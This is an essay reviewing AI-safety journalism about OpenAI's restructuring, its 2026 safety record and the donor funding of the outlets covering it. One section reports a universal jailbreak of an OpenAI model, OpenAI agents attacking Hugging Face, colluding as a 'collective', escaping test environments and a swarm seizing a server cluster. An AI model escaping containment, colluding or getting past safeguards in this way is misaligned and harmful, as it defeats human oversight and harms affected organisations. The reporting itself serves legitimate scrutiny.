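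Outsiders had trouble finding out why people left OpenAI because departing staff had to sign strict nondisclosure and non-disparagement agreements or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the threat in May 2024, after Vox exposed it. Lovely discussed such agreements in his New York Times essay of 29 September 2024. He argued that existing whistleblower law is inadequate because it mainly protects people who report illegal acts, and an AI company can do something very dangerous without breaking any law. He wanted Congress to protect employees who warn the public or the government about such dangers.

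Newsom vetoed SB 1047, including its whistleblower protections, the same day. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal whistleblower bill in May 2025 that would cover dangers to public safety as well as breaches of the law, and California's SB 53 gave some employees protection that autumn.

### How OpenAI was built

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", a phrase quoted in Chicago Booth's *Profit or Purpose?*. By 2019 it wanted more money than donors would give, so it created a for-profit arm under the nonprofit's control. Profit caps limited the first investors to 100 times what they put in, and anything above the caps would go to the nonprofit. The arm's operating agreement put its duty to the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits humanity above any obligation to make a profit.

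After the board fired Altman in November 2023, investors reportedly balked at this arrangement. In 2024 OpenAI planned to turn the for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. The nonprofit would no longer control it. Investors had reportedly won the right to reclaim $26.6 billion if OpenAI didn't restructure in time.

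Transformer covered the question of price early, with an October 2024 article by Lynette Bye that reported experts' fears that the nonprofit would get too little for what it was giving up. Obsolete made the restructuring its main story of 2025, and Lovely's *Reporting on OpenAI's restructuring* collects seven posts on it. The first, in February, explained how Musk's offer of about $100 billion for control of OpenAI complicated the question of what the company owed its nonprofit.

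### The ruling in Musk v. OpenAI

In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block the restructuring before trial. The ruling was reported in headlines as a defeat for Musk, who had given OpenAI $44 million and claimed that it had promised to remain a nonprofit, but Lovely thought this coverage missed the ruling's significance. He read the judge as doubting that Musk had standing, the right to bring the claim, while deliberately signaling that the claim might succeed if somebody else brought it. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, did have standing. Michael Dorff, a legal scholar at UCLA, told Lovely that the ruling was "a big win for Musk".

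A pseudonymous blogger, who admitted to having no legal expertise, read the order and disagreed. In a footnote, the judge had accepted Musk's standing for the purposes of his request. But she called it a "toss-up" whether his exchanges with OpenAI's founders had created a charitable trust, a binding commitment about how the organisation would use his money. Her comments in favour of an injunction all depended on there being a trust. She had written that if there was one, it would be in the public interest to stop anyone breaching it.

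The blogger had the better reading. Lovely had mentioned the trust, but he treated it as part of the question of standing, and in October he still wrote that the judge could have blocked the restructuring "if Musk had standing". But he was right that the attorneys general mattered. They had their own authority over charities, regardless of what OpenAI had promised Musk, and they did force changes. Musk's case ended in May 2026 with a verdict that he had sued too late, which left the merits undecided.

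### The letter to California's attorney general

In April 2025 Lovely wrote about the former employees, lawyers and philanthropic leaders who opposed the plan. Some of them joined Nobel laureates in signing *Not for Private Gain*, an open letter that asked the two attorneys general to stop the plan. On 5 May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. Many opponents celebrated, but the finance chief of SoftBank, which had recently agreed to invest $30 billion, said that "nothing has really changed".

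Lovely's biggest scoop of the series came twelve days later, in Obsolete's *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*. He had obtained a 13-page letter, dated 15 May, in which OpenAI's lawyers defended the new plan to Rob Bonta, the state's attorney general. Lovely disclosed that his source was Orson Aguilar, a leader of a coalition of more than 50 Californian nonprofits and community groups that the letter criticised.

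The lawyers argued that the PBC would serve the nonprofit's mission and remain under its control, as the existing company did. The nonprofit would exchange its claim on future profits for a large shareholding and have access to the PBC's technology and staff. They wrote that "many potential investors" had declined to invest because of the old structure. They also blamed much of the opposition on rivals who would profit from OpenAI's failure, and named Musk, who owns a competing AI company, nearly twenty times. They assured Bonta that the plan was the product of "careful consideration" by the nonprofit's board, but Lovely noticed that they had misspelled two board members' names.

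Their most important concession was that directors of a Delaware PBC must balance the public benefit against shareholders' interests, though they also confirmed that the nonprofit could dismiss the PBC's directors. Lovely contrasted this with the old operating agreement, which put the mission first. He pointed out that the power to dismiss directors does not change their legal duties while they are in office, and that no Delaware PBC had ever been held liable for neglecting its mission. Tyler Whitmer of Not for Private Gain told him that enforcement of the mission would pass from the attorneys general to "self interested shareholders".

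This comparison is the best piece of analysis in the series. It uses two documents and a rule of Delaware law to explain how the nonprofit could keep "control" and still lose much of the power that control had given it. But the headline on Obsolete, "OpenAI Admitted its Nonprofit Board is About to Have a Lot Less Power", attributed Lovely's own conclusion to OpenAI, whose lawyers had acknowledged only the rule.

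Some of Lovely's other inferences are weaker. He wrote that the lawyers' statement about reluctant investors directly contradicted a Bloomberg report that OpenAI's October 2024 funding round was oversubscribed. Both can be true, since many investors may refuse while the rest offer more than the company wants. OpenAI also had reason to stress the refusals, which supported its case for restructuring. Lovely disputed the claim that Microsoft had never controlled OpenAI, citing Altman's 2023 threat to take most of OpenAI's staff to Microsoft. The threat shows that Microsoft had influence, but not that it had legal control.

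He argued more persuasively against the attempt to link all the critics to Musk. Not for Private Gain told him that none of its signatories worked for a competitor and that it had taken no money from one. Aguilar complained that OpenAI was emailing his coalition's members with offers of "partnership" while implying to Bonta that they were working with Musk. The lawyers had also criticised the coalition for writing in April that OpenAI planned to remove the nonprofit's control, although that was the publicly understood plan at the time.

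The lawyers said there was "zero support" for the idea that employees had backed Altman in 2023 for the money. A former employee who had signed the letter supporting him told Lovely this was "a blatant lie", because staff had been in the middle of selling shares and people had millions of dollars at stake. But the same person said many had signed because they thought the company would otherwise die. OpenAI did not answer Lovely's request for comment.

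### What the attorneys general obtained

On 28 October 2025 the attorneys general of Delaware and California agreed not to oppose the restructuring. According to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*, their conditions included the following:

- The nonprofit alone appoints and removes the PBC's directors.
- In matters of safety and security, the directors must consider only the mission and ignore shareholders' financial interests.
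- A safety committee, led by a member of the nonprofit's board who does not sit on the PBC's, can require safety measures and stop the release of a model.
- The nonprofit has access to the PBC's models, staff and research.
- Members of the nonprofit's board meet the attorneys general's offices twice a year, and the PBC's senior staff do so every quarter. The nonprofit must give 21 days' notice of any restriction of its rights.

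Lovely acknowledged that the second condition partly met the objection he had raised in May, and he called the result a relative win on governance. He still had doubts about the people on the two boards. The boards were identical except for Zico Kolter, the head of the safety committee, so the nonprofit's directors would mostly be supervising themselves. California wanted a majority of independent directors on the PBC's board, but let the board decide who was independent. Lovely counted four of the eight directors as plausibly not independent. One was Altman, and the other three ran businesses that were OpenAI's customers or stood to gain from its work.

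Whitmer told 80,000 Hours in the podcast interview *OpenAI* that the outcome was much better than the December 2024 plan but a catastrophe compared with what the founders had promised in 2015.

The restructuring removed the profit caps, and in return the nonprofit received 26 percent of the PBC, worth about $130 billion, and a promise of more shares if OpenAI's value grows more than tenfold in 15 years. Lovely used estimates by the economist Anton Korinek, under which AGI could make OpenAI worth $30.9 trillion, to show what the caps might have been worth. The old rules would have given the nonprofit the overwhelming majority of that sum, whereas a 26 percent stake would be worth about $8 trillion, before any extra shares. Lovely conceded that such figures look like a fantasy, but said that OpenAI had done much to create it.

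He also argued that investors would fight to remove the caps only if they saw a real chance of reaching them. This is probably right, but investors didn't need to believe in AGI to want the caps gone. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* cites an estimate that the old cap went up to only about $272 billion, while OpenAI was considering a stock market listing at $1 trillion.

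### Four predictions

Lovely published *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control* in Obsolete on the day of OpenAI's announcement in May, and he scored the predictions in October.

He had predicted that the profit caps would be removed, and marked this as true. It was his safest prediction, because Altman had just announced "a normal capital structure where everyone has stock". He had also predicted that investors would accept the removal of the caps instead of reclaiming their $26.6 billion. He marked that as true too, because SoftBank had approved the remaining $22.5 billion of its investment. The approval is good evidence that SoftBank would not reclaim its money, but weaker evidence about the other investors.

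His third prediction was that the nonprofit would get tens of billions of dollars in compensation. He marked it as false because the nonprofit got $130 billion, and explained that OpenAI's valuation had soared. That explanation holds up, since a 26 percent stake would have been worth $78 billion at that spring's valuation of $300 billion.

The fourth was that the nonprofit would spend most of the money on providing OpenAI's own services to governments and other nonprofits, choosing groups that could make trouble for the company. Nobody could check this in October, because the nonprofit had not yet spent its new wealth. OpenAI announced that the first $25 billion would go to health research and to protecting society from AI's risks, a broader programme than Lovely expected, but some of that money could still buy OpenAI's products.

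Lovely concluded that the restructuring was more a political question than a legal one. The legal experts he interviewed over the year repeatedly told him that OpenAI had to prove the change would advance its mission. But the two officials who could insist on this proof were elected, and they faced a company with up to $1.5 trillion in deals and a large team of lobbyists. Altman said he had told Bonta that OpenAI would not threaten to leave California, although its executives had reportedly discussed doing so. Political pressure is a plausible explanation, but the attorneys general may instead have preferred a settlement with conditions to a long lawsuit they might lose.

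### OpenAI's safety record in 2026

In Transformer's strongest 2026 piece on OpenAI, *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (April 2026), Hashim reported that Britain's AI Security Institute had tested the safeguards on a new OpenAI model that was very good at hacking. After six hours, the institute's experts found a "universal jailbreak", a method of getting past the safeguards in general. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not verify the final version before the model's public release.

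Hashim wrote that OpenAI's fix might work, that its monitoring of users was a further protection, and that nothing would stop Anthropic from doing the same. He avoided calling the model dangerous, but objected that a private company was "grading its own homework". He concluded from this that no AI developer should have the final say on whether a model is safe to release.

That summer's attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models raised the same problem. OpenAI let in outside investigators from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. *Think people hate AI now?*, Transformer's weekly briefing by Jackson, Ford and Irwin (2026), reported that they found the agents had worked together as a "collective". In a longer article, *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, Jackson and Ford wrote that nobody responsible for advanced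 AI, including safety researchers, was prepared even for the systems that already exist.

The investigators had six days to go through more than 70,000 messages and files and 1,300 transcripts of the models' reasoning, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). They looked mostly at one week in July, although OpenAI had seen agents breaking out of their test environments as early as May.

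In September, Lovely criticized the investigation's limits as part of a broader attack in Obsolete's *The AI Race Was Already Out of Control*. OpenAI had disclosed that, after the Hugging Face attack, a swarm of agents took over a whole cluster of its research servers. Lovely considered this the most worrying event of all and wrote that the company had not let the investigators look into it. He also cited a report in The Information that OpenAI had trained its Astra model in a way that made it more capable but harder to understand. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, thought this might be "the single worst development for AI security/safety to date".

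Much of the post's credibility comes from Greenblatt's judgement, since Lovely was mainly commenting on other people's reporting. Lovely suggested that OpenAI had taken these risks because it had fallen behind Anthropic, but his only evidence was the timing. In 2025 he had found documents and interviewed the people involved, whereas the September post is closer to a manifesto and ends by recommending his book.

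The Wall Street Journal first reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. On 9 October OpenAI said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety before its short-term interests. OpenAI denied that the dismissals had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out, but did not say what the three had disclosed.

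By then Hashim's complaint had reached the business press. In *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, a Fortune article, Nolan (2026) concluded that AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents.

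## Who pays for the reporting, and the dispute over its independence

Donors worried about AI risk pay for most of Transformer and part of Obsolete. Critics say such funding compromises the journalism, although the best-known dispute was about a reporter at NBC News, not Hashim or Lovely.

### The money

Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, which manages the fortunes of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The money passes through the Tarbell Center, Transformer's publisher. Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, an entry in a database of AI safety grants, lists almost $26 million in grants to the centre since 2022. Coefficient Giving gave 89 percent of this, in five grants. Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn gave another 8 percent.

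Tallinn's gifts go through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which lists $520,000 for Tarbell in 2024, $783,000 in 2025 and $807,000 in 2026. The 2025 figure includes $200,000 apparently for matching other people's donations. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that warns about AI risks, gave $150,000, less than 1 percent of the total.

Coefficient Giving has been open about why it funded Tarbell's fellowship. When it was still called Open Philanthropy, it recommended a grant of $575,000 for the program. Longterm Wiki's *Training for Good* lists the grant at $999,000 after a revision in February 2025. The foundation filed it under "growing and empowering the community of people focused on global catastrophic risk reduction", not as support for journalism.

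Most of Tarbell's programmes pay people who work elsewhere. Its fellows train for three months and then spend nine in a newsroom, with a stipend of up to $70,000. It also offers grants for single pieces of reporting, which had risen to as much as $20,000 by June 2026 (Roush, 2026, *Tarbell Center offering grants for AI reporting*). Transformer grew out of Tarbell's residencies. A 2025 Tarbell Center fundraising page lists Hashim as its 2024 journalist in residence and says the residency became a permanent job. Transformer then had about 6,000 subscribers, and Tarbell wanted to take it past 40,000.

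The sums grew again in October 2026, when Tarbell pledged to spend $10 million on AI journalism by the end of 2027. Tani (2026), in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*, reported that the money would go to newsrooms and other ambitious projects. A year earlier, Tarbell had planned a $500,000 pilot for such grants. According to Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027*, the first grant alone gave $480,000 to *Machine Gods*, a new NPR podcast by the technology journalists Kevin Roose and Casey Newton, and NPR will get a further $250,000.

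Lovely's funding is smaller and harder to measure. A notice on Obsolete states that a grant from JueYan Zhang, made through the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, partly supports the work, but does not give the amount. Manifund's *AISTOF, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund* describes a pool of several donors' money that aims to make AI catastrophes less likely and less severe. The fund has raised more than $30 million and committed more than 150 grants. It also gave to Tarbell in 2024, according to Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, so the two outlets share a backer. Lovely has had other support, including a residency at the Omidyar Network, and he sells articles to magazines and newspapers.

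### The safeguards

Lovely's notice promises "complete editorial independence" and leaves it there. Since he works alone, readers have only his word for it.

Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics*, last updated in September 2025, bars funders from choosing or reviewing stories and requires any article about a funder to disclose the relationship. Transformer takes no advertising or sponsorship. Staff may not own shares in individual companies they cover, and a reporter whose spouse works for an AI company may not cover that company. Anyone Transformer criticises gets a chance to reply before publication.

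These are good rules, and stricter about shares than most readers would require. They have two gaps that matter in a field this small. One is that they don't require reporters to disclose friendships. Hashim worked in communications for the movement for years, so he probably knows a good number of the people he covers.

The other gap is that the disclosure rule covers Transformer's funders but not the other organisations they support. In its 2024 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund lists $1,621,000 from Tallinn for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which sponsored SB 1047, alongside his $520,000 for Tarbell's fellowship. That year Hashim, as Tarbell's journalist in residence, campaigned in print for the bill. Tallinn has also given to METR, one of the two groups whose investigation of OpenAI's escaping models Transformer reported this year. None of this suggests that Tallinn asked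 for anything. But readers of an article about METR would probably like to know that METR and Transformer share a donor, and the rules do not require Transformer to tell them.

### OpenAI's complaint to NBC News

In autumn 2025 a Tarbell fellow at NBC News reported that OpenAI had sent legal threats to nonprofits that had criticised it. Tani (2025) later revealed in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* that OpenAI had complained privately to NBC about who had paid the reporter, not about the facts in the story. The Future of Life Institute, one of the nonprofits in the story, was also a Tarbell donor, and NBC quietly added a disclosure.

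Cillian Crosson, who runs Tarbell, told Semafor that the centre keeps a "strict firewall" between its funding and its fellows' work and never directs coverage. He found it telling that OpenAI was trying to discredit the reporting "instead of addressing the factual findings". This is a fair answer to anyone who doubted the story, but OpenAI's point about the funding was also fair. Although the institute provided only a tiny share of Tarbell's income, NBC's readers were entitled to know about it.

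Tani thought that the fellows had produced real scoops, some of them critical of Anthropic as well as OpenAI. He still advised editors to think twice before accepting journalists paid by an organisation with a point of view, at a time when trust in the media was at a record low. Semafor had taken on a Tarbell fellow itself, but ended the arrangement after several weeks without publishing any of the fellow's work. An expert on nonprofit media ethics declined to give Tani an opinion because of ties to one of the organisations involved.

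At about the same time, the conservative Washington Examiner attacked the fellowship more directly. Its *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* reviewed the 2025 fellows' articles and found that AI safety and regulation were among their most frequent subjects. It concluded that donors were paying to put reporters into newsrooms, where the reporters then amplified the donors' concerns.

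The review is weak evidence for that conclusion. It did not compare the fellows with other reporters on the same beat, who also write a lot about safety and regulation. Its list of suspicious subjects includes deepfakes, cheating, bigoted chatbots and the energy use of data centres. Those are mostly the concerns of the AI ethics camp, which has often accused effective altruists of neglecting them. The Examiner itself mentioned a simpler explanation for the negative stories, which is that negative headlines attract more readers.

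Neither article mentions Transformer, Hashim or Lovely. The critics' arguments do apply to the two men, but it helps to separate three charges: that donors dictate stories, that donors' funding determines which reporters have work and which subjects get covered, and that the writers are advocates.

### Whether donors dictate stories

Nobody has produced an example of a donor ordering or changing a sentence. OpenAI's complaint, as Tani describes it, did not identify one, and neither did the Examiner's review. People familiar with the arrangements at Bloomberg, NBC and The Verge's parent company told Tani that fellows answer to their host's editors, not to Tarbell.

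Transformer lacks that second layer of protection. Tarbell publishes it, and Hashim helps lead Tarbell, which asks the donors for money. A funder that provides 89 percent of Tarbell's grants would not need to give orders to influence coverage, since everyone there knows that Tarbell would lose most of its grant money if the funder lost interest. The written rules can stop a donor from editing an article, but the editor still knows who the donor is and could be influenced by that.

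Coverage that might annoy the donors is therefore a better test of independence than any policy. Anthropic is a good test case because Tani describes Coefficient Giving as a foundation with ties to the company. Two of Lovely's stories do not seem to protect Anthropic. In May 2025 he reported in Obsolete that it had retreated from its safety commitments, and his earlier article on SB 1047 for The Nation also included criticism of it.

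They are less useful as tests of independence from the safety movement. On its fundraising page, the Tarbell Center tells donors that voluntary commitments "can go unenforced" without journalists to hold companies to their safety policies, so a report that Anthropic has broken its word is the kind of work those donors hope to fund.

Articles about the movement itself are stronger evidence of independence. Transformer has covered the movement's insularity and how Anthropic's employees plan to use their money, some of which could go to causes that Coefficient Giving also supports. Lovely disagrees with his backers on a larger question. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which gave him a grant, lists technical alignment among its areas of work, while he argues that solving alignment is neither necessary nor sufficient.

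Neither outlet seems to have attempted a long, hostile investigation of Coefficient Giving. According to Tani, the stories that have bothered the foundation most came from Politico, which reported in 2023 that a group the foundation had "effectively created" was funding fellows who worked on AI in Senate offices. The charge that donors dictate stories lacks evidence, but readers should not rely on Transformer to investigate its own main funder.

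### Whether donors decide what exists

This charge is much stronger, and Tarbell's own documents support it. On its fundraising page, Tarbell gives several reasons why newsrooms will fail to cover AI with enough urgency. Most are about money and staff, like Hashim's complaints about the press. But one is "scepticism among journalists" that transformative AI could arrive within 20 years or threaten society, which Tarbell blames mainly on journalists' failure to engage with the evidence. Tarbell wants every major newsroom to have a team that understands these risks, and it hopes to support 10,000 stories by 2030.

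That is a plan to change what the press covers. It works because newsrooms are short of money. The Washington Examiner's best observation was that NBC took on its Tarbell fellow, whose salary it did not have to pay, a month before announcing major layoffs. The fellowship grew from 7 people in 2024 to 16 in 2025. Without Coefficient Giving, Transformer would probably not exist in anything like its present form, and its six staff members would be covering other subjects or looking for work.

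Tarbell's defenders can reply that somebody always decides which journalism gets paid for. Advertisers, newspaper owners and other foundations have long done so. The Ford Foundation's *Pulitzer Center on Crisis Reporting* records grants of $525,000 to train 1,000 journalists in covering AI. The stated aim is to refocus policy debate on "real-world stories rather than hypothetical scenarios". This is nearly the opposite of what Hashim asks of the press, and the foundation is just as open about wanting to shift the debate.

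The Pulitzer Center also runs an AI fellowship, with up to $25,000 for each journalist. The Center's *As Big Tech's Warnings Make Headlines, Meet the New AI Accountability Fellows* (2026) accuses the industry of "capturing media through grantmaking" and of promoting "extinction narratives". Each fellow must now write an impact plan as well as an investigation. Both sides of the old dispute between the ethics and safety camps therefore now have grants for reporters.

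Tarbell's grants also fund reporting on more than extinction risk. In June 2026, it invited applications on subjects including AI's effects on workers, the use of AI by governments and militaries, and developments in China. Reporters who dismiss the idea of AGI could apply under most of these subjects.

These replies show that Tarbell is behaving normally, but they don't refute the charge. If its donors are wrong about where AI is going, the press will spend too much time on the wrong subject even if every article is accurate, and firewalls and disclosure can't correct that. The best protection is for people with other views to fund reporting too.

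Even some sympathisers question whether the money is still needed. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in a review that Manifund reproduces, liked the programme but wrote that he had no trouble finding technology reporting and that there was more of it every day. Tallinn had given Mowshowitz himself an unconditional $200,000 in 2024, which illustrates how few donors this field has.

### Whether the writers are advocates

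Hashim and Lovely are advocates at least some of the time. In an article plainly meant to help SB 1047 pass, they accused a16z of lying, and in his book Lovely asks readers to help stop the race to AGI. Transformer as a whole is more restrained, since it publishes outside writers who disagree with its editors.

Tarbell encourages a degree of advocacy too. It told potential applicants that journalists can "drive engagement with specific policy proposals" in *Applications for the 2026 Tarbell Fellowship are open*, a notice on the effective altruism movement's online forum. People in the movement see Transformer as useful to them. Charbel-Raphael Segerie, commenting on Tarbell's fundraising page, called it "critical epistemic infrastructure for the community".

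Both men can answer that opinionated journalism is respectable when the writer admits his opinions. Lovely's readers know what he wants, and Hashim disclosed his past when he launched Transformer. Their work usually cites documents that a hostile reader can check. That is a good defence of their honesty, but it doesn't make their judgement neutral, and the errors in their joint article on SB 1047 all made the bill look milder than it was.

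Coverage of political spending may show the same tilt. In 2025 Hashim wrote that Leading the Future, the super PAC backed by a16z, planned to "throw obscene amounts of money at politicians". By October 2026 AI safety committees were spending heavily too, and Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported at the top of their briefing, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, that these committees had become "a major funding force". They deserve credit for reporting this so prominently, but their wording is much politer than Hashim's earlier description of Leading the Future's plans.

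The charge of advocacy still stands, but it has little to do with funding. Lovely wrote for socialist magazines before he covered AI, and Hashim had worked for the effective altruism movement before Tarbell took him on. The donors chose people who already held these views and gave them more time to write.

### OpenAI's own grants

OpenAI also funds journalism. Tofel (2026), in *How to Think About All That Funding from Open AI*, calculates that the company has distributed $25 million in cash to American newsrooms over the last few years, about as much as Tarbell has received in total. The money went through OpenAI's own People First AI Fund and two intermediaries that support local news, the American Journalism Project and the Lenfest Institute. Microsoft and Google have given far less, and Anthropic has not contributed.

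Tofel used to run the business side of ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, and discloses that both intermediaries are occasional clients. He does not want newsrooms to refuse the money, but he thinks OpenAI almost certainly regards it as marketing that may also soften enthusiasm for regulating or taxing the company. He expects the grants to stop one day, as Facebook's did, and worries that larger gifts make editors more reluctant to offend the giver.

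Much of this applies to Tarbell. In both cases, a donor with an interest in how people see AI is supporting newsrooms that cannot easily refuse the money. Tofel's advice on disclosure also fits both. He wants newsrooms that build AI tools with a company's money to name the company, not just the intermediary. OpenAI itself named a donor behind an intermediary when it pointed out to NBC that the Future of Life Institute was one of Tarbell's funders. By Tofel's standard, a local paper with a grant from OpenAI through Lenfest should disclose the grant when it writes about OpenAI.

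OpenAI's funding raises more concern about independence than Coefficient Giving's in one respect and less in another. Newsrooms that take OpenAI's money may have to investigate the company, which is also fighting publishers in court over its use of their articles. Coefficient Giving sells no AI models, so its interest is mostly in seeing its opinions prevail. But much of OpenAI's money helps newsrooms use AI, and a newsroom can take a grant for software without changing what it covers, whereas Tarbell pays its fellows specifically to report on AI.

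Tofel is less worried about the fortunes that individuals are making from AI, because he expects many donors with different motives. He may be right about journalism in general, but this is less certain for the kind that Hashim and Lovely practise, where one foundation provides most of the money and the most likely new donors are Anthropic employees who already share the foundation's concerns.
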